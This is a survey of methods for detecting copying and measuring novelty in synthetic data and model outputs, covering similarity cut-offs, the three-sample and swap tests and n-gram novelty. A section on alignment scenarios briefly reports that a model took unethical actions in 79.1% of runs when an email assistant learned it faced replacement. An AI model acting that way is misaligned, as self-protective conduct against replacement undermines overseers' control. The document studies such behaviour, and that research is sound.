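Embeddings are better than word overlap at catching rewording. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) gives the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which have no words in common but nearly identical embeddings.

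However, embeddings also place texts close together when they only share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some pairs of answers contained different ideas, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have classed at least half of those pairs as copies.

Cosine similarities from different embedding models are also not directly comparable. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored how close generated prompts were to expert-written prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four general-purpose embedding models, the two generation methods they compared averaged 0.54 and 0.66. With three small models designed for search, the averages were 0.85 and 0.91. The order of the methods stayed the same, but a cut-off tuned on one group of embedding models would be wrong for the other.

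A model judge can check for borrowed ideas directly. The evaluator gives it an output and a few of the closest examples, and asks whether they share a plot, a solution or an unusual detail that two independent writers would be unlikely to both choose. Embeddings can find the closest examples, since comparing 1,000 outputs with all 15 examples would otherwise take 15,000 comparisons. In the apple problems, a good judge would detect that both the renamed and the reworded copy keep the same calculation.

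The judge also needs a baseline. The evaluator can mix in pairs of examples known to be independent and count how often the judge labels one as borrowed from the other. If this happens for 10% of these pairs, a rate of 12% among the outputs is little evidence of copying.

Having the judge quote the shared material also helps, because a verdict can be right for the wrong reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and human raters score how AI models behaved in test conversations. Their scores correlated at 0.84, but their agreement on which listed faults had occurred was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

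### The feature-sensitivity study

Tian and colleagues had reason to check for copying, because copied texts would have inflated the quantity they wanted to measure. They studied the inner workings of language models. When a model processes a word, its internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. A feature is active on a word if the autoencoder uses it for that word.

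Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it. If the texts all mention watermelons, they call it a watermelon feature. But these texts don't show whether the feature activates on most mentions of watermelons or only some. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it.

To estimate it, they searched 2 million tokens of ordinary text for passages that activated the feature. From each passage they kept the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and they collected 15 of these examples per feature. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a random draw that favoured stronger ones.

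They then gave the 15 examples to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating words marked, and asked for new texts that would activate the same feature. They told the model to keep what the examples had in common and vary only what differed among them. The prompt left out any description of the feature because, in early trials, descriptions had made the new texts less likely to activate it. All ten texts they used came from one request, because separate requests had given less varied results. The sensitivity score is the share of the ten that activate the feature.

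A copied example would not test a feature's sensitivity, because the researchers had chosen the examples for activating the feature. They also excluded any feature that activated on less than 90% of its own shortened examples, so a copy baseline that returned these examples at random would score at least 0.9 on average, whatever the feature's true sensitivity. In the largest autoencoders they tested, with about a million features each, the real averages were between 0.85 and 0.87, so copying would have made the features look more reliable than they were. Partial copying would also inflate the score. If a feature activates on 40% of new texts, but three of the ten test texts are copies that all activate it, its expected score rises from 0.4 to 0.58.

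To check for copying, Tian and colleagues measured the longest common substring, in tokens, for three kinds of pair.

| Pair of texts for the same feature | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| A generated text and an example | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

Generated texts shared short runs with the examples slightly more often than the examples did with each other, but shared longer runs slightly less often, as one would expect from a model that reuses short phrases without copying passages. The generated texts overlapped more with each other, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the model's preference for common words and phrases. They also looked for overlaps that ended on the activating words, because later words cannot affect whether a feature activates.

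These rates are shares of all pairs rather than closest-match scores, so they are insensitive to occasional copying. Each generated text forms 15 pairs with the examples, and a full copy of one example may overlap with only that one. Even if one generated text in ten were a full copy, the copies would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the 5-token rate. Tian and colleagues did not find long duplicated passages to be a problem, which makes such copying less likely, but closest-match scores would have shown whether it occurred. A substring check also cannot detect rewording, and an average over all features could hide copying for a few of them.

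The researchers also had annotators rate how closely 102 texts resembled the examples, without telling them where each text came from. The set contained 62 generated texts, 24 real activating examples and 16 texts generated for an unrelated feature. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one generated text "unrelated", and they rated all 16 texts for other features "unrelated" or "weakly related".

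The ratings support the study's method, but they are not evidence against copying. All 62 generated texts had failed to activate the feature, and copies would usually have activated it, so the sample would have excluded most copies. A copy would also have deserved the rating "indistinguishable".

Undetected copying would not undermine the main finding. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Because copying raises scores, accounting for it could only increase the number of unreliable features.

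### Similarity cut-offs in synthetic data

Developers of synthetic data often use closest-match scores to discard outputs automatically. *Self-Instruct* discarded any output that scored 0.7 or higher on ROUGE-L against a handwritten seed or an earlier output, which limited both copying and repetition. It would not have kept both "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug", because they share five of their six words in the same order and score 0.83.

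*SeRL* (2025) kept the 0.7 rule, but other recent filters use embeddings. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a ServiceNow model trained on synthetic records to detect unsafe or manipulative text. Its developers discarded a new record if its ROUGE-L score with any existing record was above 0.9 or its embedding similarity was above 0.7. The ROUGE-L rule removes only near-exact copies, so it would keep both cat sentences, though the embedding rule might reject one.

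Lingo and Chhajer use only embeddings to detect duplicates. They had GPT-5-mini produce ideas in 200 separate batches of five and discarded any idea whose cosine similarity to an already accepted idea was above 0.85. Their prompts also told the model to avoid the ten most recent ideas. The filter limits repetition among the outputs, but it will catch copies of examples the model was given to imitate only if the developer stores those examples with the accepted ideas.

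Without any filter or memory, 34% of the exam questions in the last 50 batches nearly duplicated questions from the first 50. With the filter, none did, but this was guaranteed because Lingo and Chhajer used the same cosine similarity threshold, 0.85, to filter questions and to count near-duplicates. They repeated the check with a second embedding model on a different task, generating ideas for sustainable packaging. It also found no near-duplicates among the filtered ideas, but it found only 0.8% among the unfiltered ones, compared with 4.0% under the original embeddings.

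The share of rejected outputs is therefore also worth reporting. With the same filters on the packaging task, Lingo and Chhajer rejected 30.1% of the ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5 as duplicates and 5.7% of those from GPT-5-mini. A reader who saw only the accepted ideas could not tell how much more Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself.

Lowering the cut-off makes a dataset more varied but smaller. Out of 1,000 packaging ideas, the full method accepted 869 at a cut-off of 0.80, 950 at 0.85, 994 at 0.90 and 999 at 0.95. The best setting also seems to depend on the material. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers on the accepted texts and scored them with F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Raising the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.90 increased F1 from 12.7% to 44.9% for exam questions, mainly because more training examples were accepted. For packaging ideas, F1 fell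 from 30.5% to 14.2%, but the task also became harder because the number of categories rose from 9 to 22.

### Short and formulaic texts

A fixed cut-off is least reliable for short texts, where changing one word can change the score a lot. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Peru?" score 0.83 on ROUGE-L, the same as the cat sentences, although a geography quiz could use both questions and a collection of stories would hardly need both cat sentences. "Define photosynthesis briefly" and "Define osmosis briefly" also differ by one word, but they score 0.67 and would pass the 0.7 filter.

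Formulaic texts cause false alarms because they share a template. If two test items begin with the same 40 words of instructions and end with ten-word questions that have no words in common, their ROUGE-L score is 0.8. Removing the template before scoring prevents these false alarms, and evaluators of writing style use similar masking.

Pan and colleagues compared the files attached to their generated tasks with the documents in the GDPval benchmark, using the share of distinct 5-grams that two files had in common. The closest matches averaged 0.005, with a maximum of 0.125. But two different issues of the US Treasury Bulletin scored 0.36, so a cut-off of 0.3 would have wrongly treated them as duplicates.

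Developers sometimes want near-duplicates. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) generates ethical dilemmas in matched pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. The right behaviour depends on that fact, so a model has to take it into account. A strict similarity filter could remove one dilemma from each pair and lose the contrast between them.

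A better cut-off is based on how similar the examples are to each other. The evaluator scores each example's similarity to its closest match among the other examples, then flags any output whose similarity to its closest example is higher than nearly all of these scores. The cut-off will be high for geography questions and low for short stories. With only 15 examples the estimate is rough, and a significance test can show whether the difference between the outputs' scores and the examples' scores could be due to chance.

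### Checks on generated alignment scenarios

Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves honestly and safely, often in an invented situation where doing so has a downside. Researchers increasingly generate these situations with language models, but the checks they publish mostly measure how realistic the situations are.

Petrova and Burden assembled 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, deception and resistance to being shut down. Some came from the automated tools Bloom and Petri, and the researchers wrote others by hand from documented incidents and their own experience testing models. People reviewed all the machine-generated scenarios for realism, difficulty and fit with the intended behaviour. Raters then scored 100 scenarios from 1 to 5, with five raters for each. The average scores were 4.35 for clarity, 4.23 for relevance, 4.17 for fit, 3.91 for naturalness and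 3.86 for plausibility.

The main text reports no score for how much the scenarios resemble each other or the material behind them. Realism ratings cannot substitute for one, since a scenario copied from a real incident would probably seem very plausible. Without diversity scores, one of the paper's main results is also harder to interpret. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which Petrova and Burden interpret as general alignment, accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Scores would also move together if scenarios for different behaviours reused the same few plots. Comparing scenarios across behaviours would show whether this is a serious concern.

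*SIGMA* uses generated scenarios for training instead of testing. Zhang and colleagues had a model write seed scenarios from a short list of domains and threats, then used a separate call to the same model to remove unsuitable or repetitive ones. The model generated 7,137 pairs of tasks from the remaining 935 seeds, between seven and eight per seed. *SIGMA*'s automated checks cover the format, the grading criteria, agreement with the written principles for the model's behaviour, and difficulty. None compares a task with its seed or with other tasks from that seed.

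The training results give some indirect evidence of repetition. Before training, the model took unethical actions in 79.1% of runs on a test in which an email assistant learns that it faces replacement. After training on one attempt at a task pair per seed, the rate was 9.8%. It was 1.1% with two attempts, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight. The extra tasks may have added little because they resembled the earlier ones, but the rate also had little room left to fall.

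Outside alignment, Pan and colleagues compared generated tasks with their seeds, which are one-line descriptions of job duties, and found an average embedding similarity of 0.33. That is low, but the score might be low even for an assignment that followed its seed closely, because a detailed assignment is so different in form from a one-line description.

Truong and colleagues measure both diversity and closeness to the seeds, but they treat closeness as desirable. They generated prompts that school social workers might give a chatbot, using prompts written by social workers as seeds. Their content-realism score uses the distance d between the embeddings of the generated prompts and those of the seeds, defined as the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The score is 1 − (d − d_near)/(d_far − d_near), limited to the range from 0 to 1, where d_near is the typical distance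 between random resamples of the seeds and d_far is the typical distance from the seeds to random vectors.

A baseline that copied every seed once would have a distance of 0 and a perfect realism score. Its diversity score would not show the copying, because the seeds differ from one another. Models may copy in practice too. Truong and colleagues found that including seeds in the prompt reduced the range of relevant situations by 3.44% on average, and they suspect that the model stayed close to the seeds instead of exploring further.

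They also recommend measuring the distance from each generated prompt to its nearest seed, as a second check on realism. An evaluator could use the same distances to look for copying by comparing them with the distances between seeds. A generated prompt that is much closer to a seed than the seeds are to each other may be a copy.

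## Testing whether outputs are closer to the examples than chance allows

Good outputs should resemble the examples, so a high similarity score does not prove copying. The evaluator needs to know how similar to the examples a new text would be without copying. The examples' similarity to each other gives a rough estimate, but held-out texts, which the model never saw, give a better one because they are compared with exactly the same examples as the outputs are. Jung and An's inflation index for style scores also uses held-out texts.

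Suppose a teacher has 30 exam questions, puts a random 15 in the prompt and holds out the other 15. If the model's questions are much closer to the 15 in the prompt than the held-out questions are, the model may have copied. Most of the tests below come from research on image generators, where the training images correspond to the examples in the prompt.

### The three-sample test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It works with any distance measure, such as 1 minus ROUGE-L for text.

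1. For each output, find the distance to the closest example.
2. For each held-out text, find the distance to the closest example.
3. Pair every output with every held-out text, and count the pairs in which the output is farther from the examples. This count is U.
4. Compare U with half the number of pairs, which is the expected count if outputs and held-out texts are equally close to the examples.

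With m outputs and n held-out texts, the test score is Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). The denominator is the standard deviation of U when both sets of distances follow the same distribution. In that case, Z falls below −1.64 only about 5% of the time. With 30 outputs and 30 held-out texts, there are 900 pairs. If the output is farther from the examples in only 270 of them, Z is (270 − 450)/67.6, or −2.7, which is below −1.64 and so counts as evidence of copying. A large positive Z means the outputs are farther from the examples than real texts are, so the model imitates the source poorly.

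A model can copy some examples while writing poor imitations of others. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divide the data into clusters, compute Z within each, and average the results, giving more weight to clusters with more held-out items.

The test can miss copying even with clusters. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a generator that imitates 2,000 points scattered along two crescents. Some of its outputs were slightly shifted copies of 20 of those points, and the rest were too widely scattered. The scattered outputs offset the copies, so the test without clusters found no copying even when 40% of the outputs were copies. With 20 clusters, using the worst cluster's score, the test detected copying at 30% and 40% but not at 10% or 20%.

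### Scores for individual outputs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying pointwise, meaning around each example separately. A neighbourhood B contains all possible texts within some distance of an example. The share of the source's texts that fall in B is p(B), and the share of the model's outputs that do is q(B). An output in B counts as a copy if q(B) ≥ λp(B) and p(B) ≤ γ. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how over-represented B must be among the outputs, and γ, which caps the share of the source's texts that B can contain.

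The experiment used λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025. Suppose one in 5,000 of a teacher's questions, but one in 100 of the model's, would be as close to "Which river flows through Paris?" as the Cairo version is. Then p(B) is 0.0002, which is below γ, and q(B) is 0.01, which is more than λ times p(B), so those outputs count as copies. On the crescents, this method detected copying even at 10%.

p(B) is hard to estimate because 15 examples are too few to measure the frequency of something that happens once in 5,000 texts. The method extrapolates from larger neighbourhoods by assuming that the data thin out smoothly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the data can be arbitrarily unsmooth, the number of examples needed for reliable detection has no upper limit. The definition also misses transformed copies, such as training images with a colour filter added or, if the distance is based on shared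 words, translations of the examples.

The authenticity score is simpler and needs no held-out texts. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, call an output unauthentic if it is closer to its nearest example than that example is to any other example. For instance, an output is unauthentic if it is 0.2 from its nearest example and that example is 0.5 from the next closest example to it. The score is the share of outputs that are authentic.

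Alaa and colleagues applied this score to a 2020 contest to generate artificial intensive-care records. The judges had ranked the 16 entries by how well prediction models trained on the artificial data performed. The winning entry had added random noise to real patients' records, and it was among the least authentic. But an output that wasn't copied can also be close to an example by chance, so the score needs a baseline, which computing the same score for held-out texts would provide.

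The calibrated distance is meant to reduce false alarms from examples that resemble many others. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that with a strict cut-off on plain distance, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies and green landscapes, which look alike even in unrelated photographs. Business letters that open with "Thank you for your letter" would cause the same false alarms. The calibrated distance divides the output's distance to its nearest example by α times the average distance between that example and its n nearest neighbours among the other examples. The study used α = 0.5 and n = 50.

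One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. A real copy was slightly farther from its source, at 0.07, but almost all other training images were more than 0.2 from the copy. With the calibrated score, the researchers found copies of 1,280 training images among about a million generated ones. But the evaluator has to tune n and the cut-off for each collection, and an evaluator with only 15 examples cannot use 50 neighbours.

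### What the scores respond to

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, checked whether these scores detect copying. They took 13 image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored their outputs first against the training images and then against test images not used in training. Signs of copying should have disappeared with the test images, but the three-sample and authenticity scores hardly changed.

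A simpler experiment suggests why. They drew 1,000 training points from five clusters and scored artificial models whose behaviour they knew. The reversed score in the last column is their modified three-sample test, which tests whether training points are closer than held-out points to their closest outputs.

| Artificial model | Authentic outputs | Three-sample score | Reversed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
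| New points from the true distribution | 41.2% | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the centre of each cluster | 20.0% | −16.14 | −0.86 |
| Copies of training points | 0.0% | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| New points, spread 1.5 times too wide | 46.6% | 7.16 | −0.62 |
| New points, spread 4.5 times too wide | 77.3% | 18.42 | 1.37 |

The authenticity measure classed 58.8% of a perfect model's outputs as copies, and its score improved as the outputs became less realistic. The three-sample score was correct for the perfect model, but it indicated strong copying by a model that returned only the cluster centres. The reversed score avoided this mistake because it treats training and held-out points alike, but it did not closely track the share of copies that Stein and colleagues found in the real generators' outputs. They recommend using the calibrated distance to search for copies directly, but not to rank models,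 because of the tuning.

### The swap test

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, treat seen and held-out items alike when calculating the p-value too. If the examples are a random half of a pool, a model that takes nothing from them should produce outputs that are, on average, no closer to them than to any other random half. The evaluator can check this by pooling the seen and held-out texts, repeatedly relabelling them at random, and recomputing the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, that give a statistic at least as large as the real labelling does.

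Suppose a quiz writer has six questions, puts three chosen at random in the prompt and holds out the other three. The model writes ten new questions, and the evaluator finds which of the original six is closest to each. The three questions in the prompt are closest to 4, 3 and 2 of the new ones, and the held-out questions to 1, 0 and 0. The statistic is the number of new questions that are closest to one in the prompt, here 9.

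There are 20 ways to label three of the six questions as seen. Apart from the real labelling, all of them give totals of 8 or less, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the smallest value possible with three seen and three held-out texts. If the counts were instead 4, 3 and 1 for the seen questions and 2, 0 and 0 for the others, the real total would be 8 and one other labelling would give 9, so p would be 2/20, or 0.10.

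Larger sets have too many possible labellings to try them all. For example, 15 seen and 15 held-out texts can be labelled in about 155 million ways. The evaluator instead draws B random relabellings and computes p = (1 + k)/(1 + B), where k is the number of relabellings whose result equals or exceeds the real one. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p is 0.005.

If the split was random, the test is valid for any statistic and any number of texts. If a model's outputs do not depend on which texts were in the seen half, the p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

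### Typical outputs and copied outputs

The three-sample test has no such guarantee. A model that had no access to the examples can still produce texts closer to them than held-out texts are, if its texts are more typical than those people write. Majhi and Bagchi show this with random points in ten dimensions. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from the same bell-shaped distribution and compared them with 500 outputs from each of four artificial models, three of which had no access to the training points.

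| Model | Average distance to nearest training point | Three-sample Z | Swap test p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread 0.7 times the true one, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| True spread, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Spread 1.3 times the true one, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| True spread, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The held-out points were 2.14 from the nearest training point on average. The first model's outputs fall in the crowded middle of the distribution, so they are close to all real points, both training and held-out. The three-sample test wrongly indicates copying here, and its score for this model is more extreme than its score for the model that does copy. The swap test gives p = 0.91 because the outputs are as close to the held-out points as to the training points.

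Text from language models may well cause the same false alarm. Luo and colleagues found that it tends to be more uniformly predictable than human writing, so it could be closer to the examples than most human writing is, even when none of its sentences are copied.

Majhi and Bagchi also trained 29 image generators on CIFAR-10 and drew 500 images from each. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between a real image and its nearest neighbour. For four generators, at least a fifth of the outputs were copies. Another 24 produced at most six copies each, and the researchers set aside the remaining one as borderline.

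| Statistic | How the p-value was found | Copiers detected (of 4) | Others flagged (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-sample Z | Standard formula | 4 | 10 |
| Share of outputs closest to a training image | Swap test | 4 | 7 |
| Three-sample Z | Swap test | 4 | 5 |
| Number of near-duplicates | Swap test | 4 | 0 |

The last statistic is the number of outputs that nearly duplicate a training image, minus the number that nearly duplicate a held-out one. The choice of statistic matters because a model's outputs can be closer to its training images without copying any. Of 500 outputs from a network trained on only 50 images, 83.6% were closer to a training image than to any held-out image, but none was a near-duplicate. The swap test on the share of closest images gave p = 0.011, correctly indicating that the outputs depended on the training set. With a score restricted to near-duplicates,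 it gave p = 0.56. Only copying produces near-duplicates of particular training images, so counting them leaves out general similarity to the training set.

The restriction also makes copying easier to detect. The researchers replaced some of a non-copying model's 500 outputs with slightly altered copies, each of a different training image. With ten copies, the near-duplicate count gave a significant result in all five trials at both levels of alteration. The share of closest images did so reliably only with about 50 copies.

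The count still depends on the definition of a near-duplicate. Raising the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical spacing changed the verdict for three of six borderline generators. Majhi and Bagchi prefer a statistic that combines all cut-offs up to the chosen limit, which changed the verdict for two of the six. With a random split, their statistic flagged one of the 24 non-copiers, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce.

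### Using the test on text

All these experiments used images or synthetic points, and nobody appears to have run the swap test on model-written text yet. The test also works for text, because its proof depends on the random split, not the kind of data. A teacher could apply it to exam questions by splitting the questions at random before writing the prompt.

The split between seen and held-out examples has to be random. If the teacher puts the best questions in the prompt and holds back the weaker ones, a model that writes good questions will write questions closer to the seen ones even if it copies nothing. A similar bias arises when the held-out texts come from a later year or cover another topic. The evaluator should also remove near-duplicates from the pool before splitting it, because otherwise a copy of a seen text also counts as a copy of its held-out near-duplicate.

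The number of different examples copied matters more than the number of copies. If all ten outputs in the quiz copied the same seen question, half of the 20 labellings would still put that question in the seen group, so p would be 0.5. With 15 seen and 15 held-out texts, the model has to copy at least four different examples before a near-duplicate count can give a p-value below 0.05. More held-out texts help, as long as each relabelling keeps the original group sizes. With 15 seen and 135 held-out texts, copying two different examples can give a p-value of about 0.009. An evaluator with many prompts and a few examples for each can also relabel within each prompt and add up the counts.

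The distance measure should match the kind of copying that matters. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found a much higher rate of memorised training data with embeddings than with string matching. Embeddings also tend to place texts on the same topic close together, but this matters less here because in a random split it affects seen and held-out texts alike.

The image studies' cut-off may not suit text either. For the four quiz questions in the first section, a quarter of the median distance to the nearest neighbour corresponds to a ROUGE-L of about 0.82, so the cut-off would narrowly miss the Cairo question, at 0.80. The evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, and check what kinds of pairs it flags.

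To test a single example, the evaluator can measure its similarity to the closest output, then do the same for each held-out text. If all N held-out texts score lower than the example, p is 1/(N + 1), so 19 texts are enough to reach p = 0.05. But testing 15 examples at that threshold would produce 0.75 false alarms on average even if the model copied nothing, so the evaluator needs to correct for multiple tests.

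The comparison texts must also be as relevant to the prompt as the example is. Majhi and Bagchi took 2,365 images that a model had not memorised and ranked each against random images by similarity to outputs generated from that image's caption. This test wrongly identified 596 of the images as memorised, because a caption describes its image and steers the output towards it. A prompt about rivers will likewise bring outputs closer to an example about rivers than to a held-out question about metals.

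Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, apply this kind of single-text test to language models, though they test for memorised training data instead of copied prompt examples. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and for about 1.8% of passages that were not in its training data but matched them on source, format and length. The model could continue these unseen passages correctly because the words were predictable, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation consisted of false positives.

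Other text studies use simpler controls. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes four books published after the models were trained and reports that the models reproduced none of the text unique to those books. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compares how close a model's outputs are to the fine-tuning texts before and after fine-tuning. This comparison needs no held-out texts, but fine-tuning is supposed to bring outputs closer to the texts' style and topics, so a rise in similarity is not necessarily copying.

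Some papers still use fixed cut-offs with no control. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines copying through preset thresholds on measures such as the longest common substring and BLEU. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) takes a maximum ROUGE-L below 0.2 as a sign of low memorisation, and its two systems score 0.1446 and 0.1460. But three of the four quiz questions score above 0.2 with their closest neighbour, and none is a copy of another. Scoring held-out reviews against the same training reviews would show whether the systems' scores are low for that kind of text.

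## Measuring novelty against the training data

An output can differ from every conditioning example and still be a copy, because a model can reproduce text from its training data. If the model in the quiz example returned "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", the question would count as new under every comparison described so far, although quiz books and websites have printed it many times. This might not matter to a teacher, but it should matter to a researcher who wants to test the reasoning of other models, because their training data probably included the question and its answer.

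### Searching the corpus for n-grams

McCoy and colleagues started this line of work in 2021 with a set of analyses called RAVEN. They gave four language models, including GPT-2, the beginnings of human-written texts that the models had not trained on. They counted the novel n-grams in each continuation, meaning those that occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the text. They used the human continuations of the same texts as a baseline for normal overlap.

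For the three models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2–3% of the 2-grams were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. For 3-grams, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For sequences longer than five or six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The models mostly kept to familiar short phrases but joined them into new sentences. In extreme cases, though, GPT-2 reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long.

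Modern training corpora are thousands of times larger than that Wikipedia collection, so researchers first build a searchable index. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, the 334-billion-token collection used to train the Pythia models. For each token in an output, their program finds the longest run ending at that token that also occurs in the corpus. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the corpus, but the index needs about 29 bytes of memory per token, or nearly 10 terabytes for the Pile.

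They illustrate the method with letters instead of tokens. If the corpus contains only "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", the longest matches ending at each letter have lengths 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1. An n-gram is novel if it is longer than the match ending at its last letter. So one of the five single letters is novel, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both four-letter runs.

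The choice of n matters because a large corpus contains nearly all very short n-grams and almost no long ones. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses n = 4, 5 and 6. Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo models, lacked 36% of the 4-grams, 60% of the 5-grams and 80% of the 6-grams in a dataset's reference solutions to practical puzzles, so a model can score higher or lower than the reference solutions. The useful range of n depends on the corpus. In the much smaller Wikipedia collection, 31% of human 3-grams were already novel.

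These percentages are hard to interpret without human text for comparison, and held-out text can be unsuitable because it may overlap with the training data. Merrill and colleagues found that 25.0% of the Pile's held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% of the 1,000-token excerpts appeared there in full. Compared with this held-out text, text from the largest Pythia model looked more novel for runs of every length. They therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

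| Length of n-gram | Novel in later human text | Novel in Pythia-12B's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

The model's text was more novel than the human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. McCoy and colleagues had found the reverse. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpora may explain the change. The earlier study's baseline was Wikipedia, whose formulaic articles share whole sentences, and this repetition may also have contributed.

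How a model picks its words also affects novelty. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes likely words even likelier, only 71% of Pythia-12B's 10-grams were novel. Many of the long sequences the model reproduced were software licences and standard code, and one 64-token sequence occurred about 45,000 times in the Pile.

### The Creativity Index

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web. It defines L-uniqueness as the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words found in the web corpus. The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness for L from 5 to 12, so it ranges from 0 to 8, with higher scores for more original wording.

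Suppose the only runs of five or more words that the 12-word sentence "The lighthouse swallowed its own shadow at the end of the day" shares with the corpus are "at the end of the day" and parts of that phrase. For L = 5 and L = 6, six of the 12 words belong to a match, so L-uniqueness is 0.5. For L = 7 to 12, nothing matches, so L-uniqueness is 1. The Creativity Index is 0.5 + 0.5 + 6 = 7. The share of novel 5-grams is 6/8, or 0.75, because two of the eight 5-grams match. L-uniqueness at L = 5 is lower because those two overlapping 5-grams cover half of the words.

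Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. They compared passages by professional writers and public figures with continuations by ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models of that period. The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average, with gaps of 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. The poems and speeches were already online, so the researchers excluded documents that quoted or cited them. Otherwise, the human scores would have been close to zero. The novel comparison is cleaner because the books came out after RedPajama's cutoff.

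An extended version also counts close paraphrases, which it finds by comparing word embeddings. Including paraphrases widened the gap for novels to 102.5%, so some of the models' apparently new phrases were rewordings of existing ones.

### Does post-training make text less novel?

Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions. Lu and colleagues compared three base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. After this training, the Creativity Index was an average of 30.1% lower when only exact matches were counted, and 8.9% lower when paraphrases were included. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models had converged on a style people like, which would reduce variety in wording more than in content.

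Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite with OLMo 7B. Post-training raised the share of 5-grams absent from its training data from 37% to 42% for story endings, from 41% to 71% for lines of poetry and from 52% to 56% for puzzle solutions. (They combine this share with a quality score in a harmonic mean, but it rose on its own too.)

They suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the disagreement. Lu and colleagues searched the web at large, while Padmakumar and colleagues searched the model's own training data, including its post-training data. A stock phrase that is common on the web but missing from a post-trained model's training data would count as reused in the first search and new in the second. Both results could then be right, because a model's text can become more conventional while overlapping less with its training data.

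Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by scoring the same outputs against both corpora. The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Padmakumar and colleagues used only one pair of models, and they gave the base model five examples of each task, which may have drawn its wording towards familiar patterns. Lu and colleagues asked for several paragraphs of a novel instead of a short story ending or a single line of verse.

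### Comparing meanings with the corpus

*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* compares meanings instead of wording, in three steps:

1. Split the training corpus into passages of 512 tokens, compute an embedding for each, and retrieve the 100 passages closest to the output.
2. Cut the output into pieces of a fixed length, from 50 to 500 tokens. For each piece, use a slower but more precise model to rerank the 100 passages and record the highest similarity.
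3. Score human texts in the same way, and divide the output's scores by the median human score for that length and kind of text.

If a piece of an output scores 0.6 and the human median is 0.5, the calibrated score is 1.2, so the piece is closer to the training data than typical human writing is. Dividing by the human median corrects for the search's bias toward short documents and information near the beginning of a document.

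The researchers applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When the models continued a human text of 1,000 tokens, SmolLM's scores were about 1 and SmolLM2's were slightly higher. Without context, the outputs were closer to the training data, especially in short pieces. This is plausibly because a model with no topic to follow produces the most typical text it has learned. But when Merrill and colleagues used the openings of training documents as prompts, the longest copied runs became longer.

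The results on model size and post-training fit the n-gram studies only in part.

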